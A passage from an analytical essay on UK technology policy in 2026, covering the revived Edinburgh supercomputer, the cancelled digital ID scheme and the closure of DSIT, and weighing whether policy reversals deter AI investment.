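The cost of that gap is hard to estimate. EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) cites an independent report that ARCHER2 produced £8 of benefit for every £1 invested, or more than £4.2bn in total. That suggests a year without a national machine could be expensive, though some researchers will find computing time elsewhere. But Parsons wrote that researchers had used the delay to adapt many common programs to run on GPUs, so more of them will work on the new machine from the first day.

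The £31m was probably not wasted, because the computer is going into an extension of an existing room on the same site. Builders started work in June 2026 and should finish in autumn 2027. Unlike Loughton, the site already has a large electricity supply, and the computer will be able to draw 24MW.

UKRI is still buying the computer, though its notice of 30 July 2026 could easily be mistaken for a second cancellation. In the notice, issued ten days after Burnham took office, UKRI (2026) announced that it would not go ahead with the planned procurement. It had decided that the contract was exempt from the Procurement Act on national security grounds, so it is making the purchase outside the usual public process.

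### The digital identity scheme

Starmer announced a digital identity scheme in September 2025, mainly to stop people working illegally. He said nobody would be able to work in Britain without a digital ID, according to Global Government Forum's *MPs urge UK government to rebuild trust following digital ID launch ‘fiasco’* (2026). SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) reports that nearly three million people signed a petition against the scheme, the second-largest in Parliament's records.

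Ministers made the ID voluntary in January 2026, allowing workers to use other proof as well. Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026) pointed out that this was a smaller change than many headlines suggested, because employers would still have to carry out digital checks. The government began to promote the ID as an easier way to use public services, but in May a committee of MPs called its handling of the scheme a "fiasco". Horton (2026), in *Government warned digital ID ‘fiasco’ damaged public trust*, reported that the committee blamed weak policy development and poor communication.

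Burnham opposed Starmer's digital ID scheme from the start, warning days after its announcement, when he was mayor of Greater Manchester, that it could take up a huge amount of time and come to nothing. He had seen this happen with the last Labour government's ID cards, which were part of his first ministerial job in the 2000s. His spokesperson announced the end of Starmer's scheme on the weekend before he took office, according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026).

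Nobody had told the officials working on the digital ID scheme that Burnham planned to scrap it. PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026) reported that the head of the Cabinet Office's civil service apologised to them two days into the new government. Burnham kept several related projects, including the GOV.UK One Login system and a digital driving licence, and gave what was left of the scheme to DCMS. The scheme had already moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, so DCMS was its third department in ten months.

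Burnham said scrapping the digital ID scheme would help pay for his cut in VAT on household electricity. Darren Jones, who had been in charge of the scheme until Burnham sacked him from the cabinet, disputed this, but reports differ on what he meant. According to Ball, Jones revealed that nobody had ever costed the scheme. PoliticsHome reported instead that Jones had called Burnham's plan to pay for the tax cut "unfunded".

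In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent fiscal forecaster, provisionally estimated that the digital ID scheme would cost £1.8bn over three years. Biometric Update's *First official cost estimate for UK gov’t digital ID plan* breaks this down into £1.3bn of capital spending and £500m of running costs. Ministers changed the scheme two months later. "Unfunded" is a more accurate description than "uncosted". Ministers had said that departments would pay from their existing budgets, but the OBR found that they had not identified any specific savings to cover the cost, as Computer Weekly reported at the time.

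Burnham's spokesperson replied that departments would put the savings they were due to make to pay for digital ID towards the tax cut. This is partly fair, because the previous government had asked departments to look for savings. But if departments had not yet found them, the money still had to come from cuts to something else. Helen Miller, director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, said the government needed about £850m of unspecified cuts to pay for the VAT measure in 2026/27. She added that much of the spending on digital ID would have been one-off investment, so cancelling it could not fund a permanent tax cut.

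Opposition politicians were confused about the money too. In January, Smart asked ministers to spend the "billions of pounds earmarked" for digital ID on the NHS and the police, although the OBR had reported two months earlier that digital ID had no identified funding. Julia Lopez, the Conservative shadow technology secretary, was more accurate in July when she said Burnham was recycling "savings that were never banked in the first place".

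The government spent about £15m on the digital ID scheme, according to PoliticsHome's *Government Spent £15m On Digital ID Before Policy Was Scrapped* (2026). This included £800,000 for a panel of 100 members of the public, who were helping with a consultation when Burnham cancelled the scheme.

If DSIT was right about the budget for the Edinburgh computer, ministers announced both projects before finding the money, which made them easy for the next prime minister to cancel.

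### When a reversal is justified

Governments ought to drop bad policies, even if that makes them inconsistent. Dunlop and Rutter defend the end of digital ID on these grounds in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*. They argue that Burnham did well to act quickly, before technical work had begun. The £15m already spent was less than 1% of the estimated cost. He had not changed his own mind, so most of the blame belongs to the people who announced the scheme without a budget or a clear purpose. The decision may also help British companies that sell identity checks, because they no longer have to compete with a free government ID.

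This defence does not work for the cancellation in Edinburgh. If the project was bad in August 2024, ministers needed to explain what had improved by June 2025, and a slightly lower price explains little. They may have wanted time to examine every promise they had inherited, which is reasonable for a new government, but they could have paused the project and set a date for a decision. The revival is easier to defend because it corrected a mistake.

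The copyright reversal is partly justified. Ministers dropped an option that most consultation respondents had rejected, but they have not replaced it.

The effect of closing DSIT depends largely on whether its structure caused its problems. Ball reported that Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, said on Bluesky that the department suffered from low morale, "perpetual restructuring" and slow progress. Computer Weekly opposed the closure but said DSIT had never worked as a coherent department. But a team can easily still have low morale and temporary managers after it moves to a new department. Hillman argued in Times Higher Education that the people in charge matter more than how the government arranges its departments. If so, closing DSIT did less harm than its supporters feared, but it was also less likely to solve anything.

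### What stayed the same under Burnham

AI policy changed much less in July 2026 than the end of DSIT might suggest. Sunak's government founded AISI in 2023, and it has survived two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. Burnham also kept Narayan, the growth zones and the Sovereign AI Fund, and refused to pause data centre construction.

The Edinburgh computer is another example. Narayan welcomed the start of construction in June, as a junior minister under Starmer. In September he returned as Burnham's AI minister to sign a steel beam, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026).

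But Burnham and Starmer belong to the same party, so this was a fairly easy test. Labour cancelled the first Edinburgh computer within a month of replacing the Conservatives. A company planning a data centre that will run for 15 years has to expect several changes of government. Reuters reported in July that Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, had a wide lead in the opinion polls. A Reform government would have less reason than Burnham to keep Labour's promises.

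### Whether inconsistency deters investment

Companies have good reason to give less weight to a promise they do not trust. For example, ministers will review the electricity discount for AI Growth Zones in 2030. A data centre in the North East with 8,000 GPUs would save about £2m a year, or £20m over the ten years from 2028. If its owner thinks there is an even chance that the discount will end after two years, the expected saving falls to £12m. The government might then pay the full £20m for a promise that the owner valued at only £12m when making its decision.

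It is harder to show that inconsistent policy has deterred any particular investment in Britain. OpenAI did not mention a change of policy when it paused Stargate UK. A more predictable government would not have got electricity to Loughton sooner unless it had also built the network faster.

Investors have also continued to put large sums into British AI since July. DataVita raised its £300m four weeks after Burnham took office, and Fractile raised more than £500m in November. The reorganisation did not deter every investor. But DataVita's lenders had probably done most of their work before Burnham arrived, and successful deals don't show how many companies chose another country.

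Economic forecasts offer little evidence on whether inconsistent policy has deterred technology investment. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, has a slightly higher forecast for business investment than the March edition. That forecast covers the whole economy, so growth elsewhere could hide a fall in technology investment. The OBR also reported sharp rises in energy prices and interest rates, which would make data centres less attractive even if government policy were consistent.

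Figures for technology investment alone would be more useful, but a few deals can distort them. Ineffable's $1.1bn round in April would make the spring look much better than the summer even if nothing else had changed. Researchers can survey investors about their concerns, but those who dislike a policy may exaggerate its effect. The best evidence would come from a company that had planned a project in Britain, moved it abroad and could show that a policy change was the reason.

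Parliamentary and audit reports provide better evidence of government waste than of investors' decisions. The Home Affairs Committee's *Mandatory to manageable* (2026), which called digital ID a fiasco, was about a public service and the public's trust in it. The Public Accounts Committee's *Digital ID* refers to a 2019 inquiry into GOV.UK Verify, an earlier identity system that missed all its original performance targets. These reports might make a software company more cautious about government contracts, but they have little bearing on where to build a data centre.

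Small companies probably have the most to lose from reorganisations. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that people who work on technology policy would suddenly have to deal with three times as many officials. OpenAI can hire staff to do that, but a start-up with ten employees usually can't. Another consultant, who works closely with the government, said in July that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. A young company waiting for its first public contract could run out of money before then.
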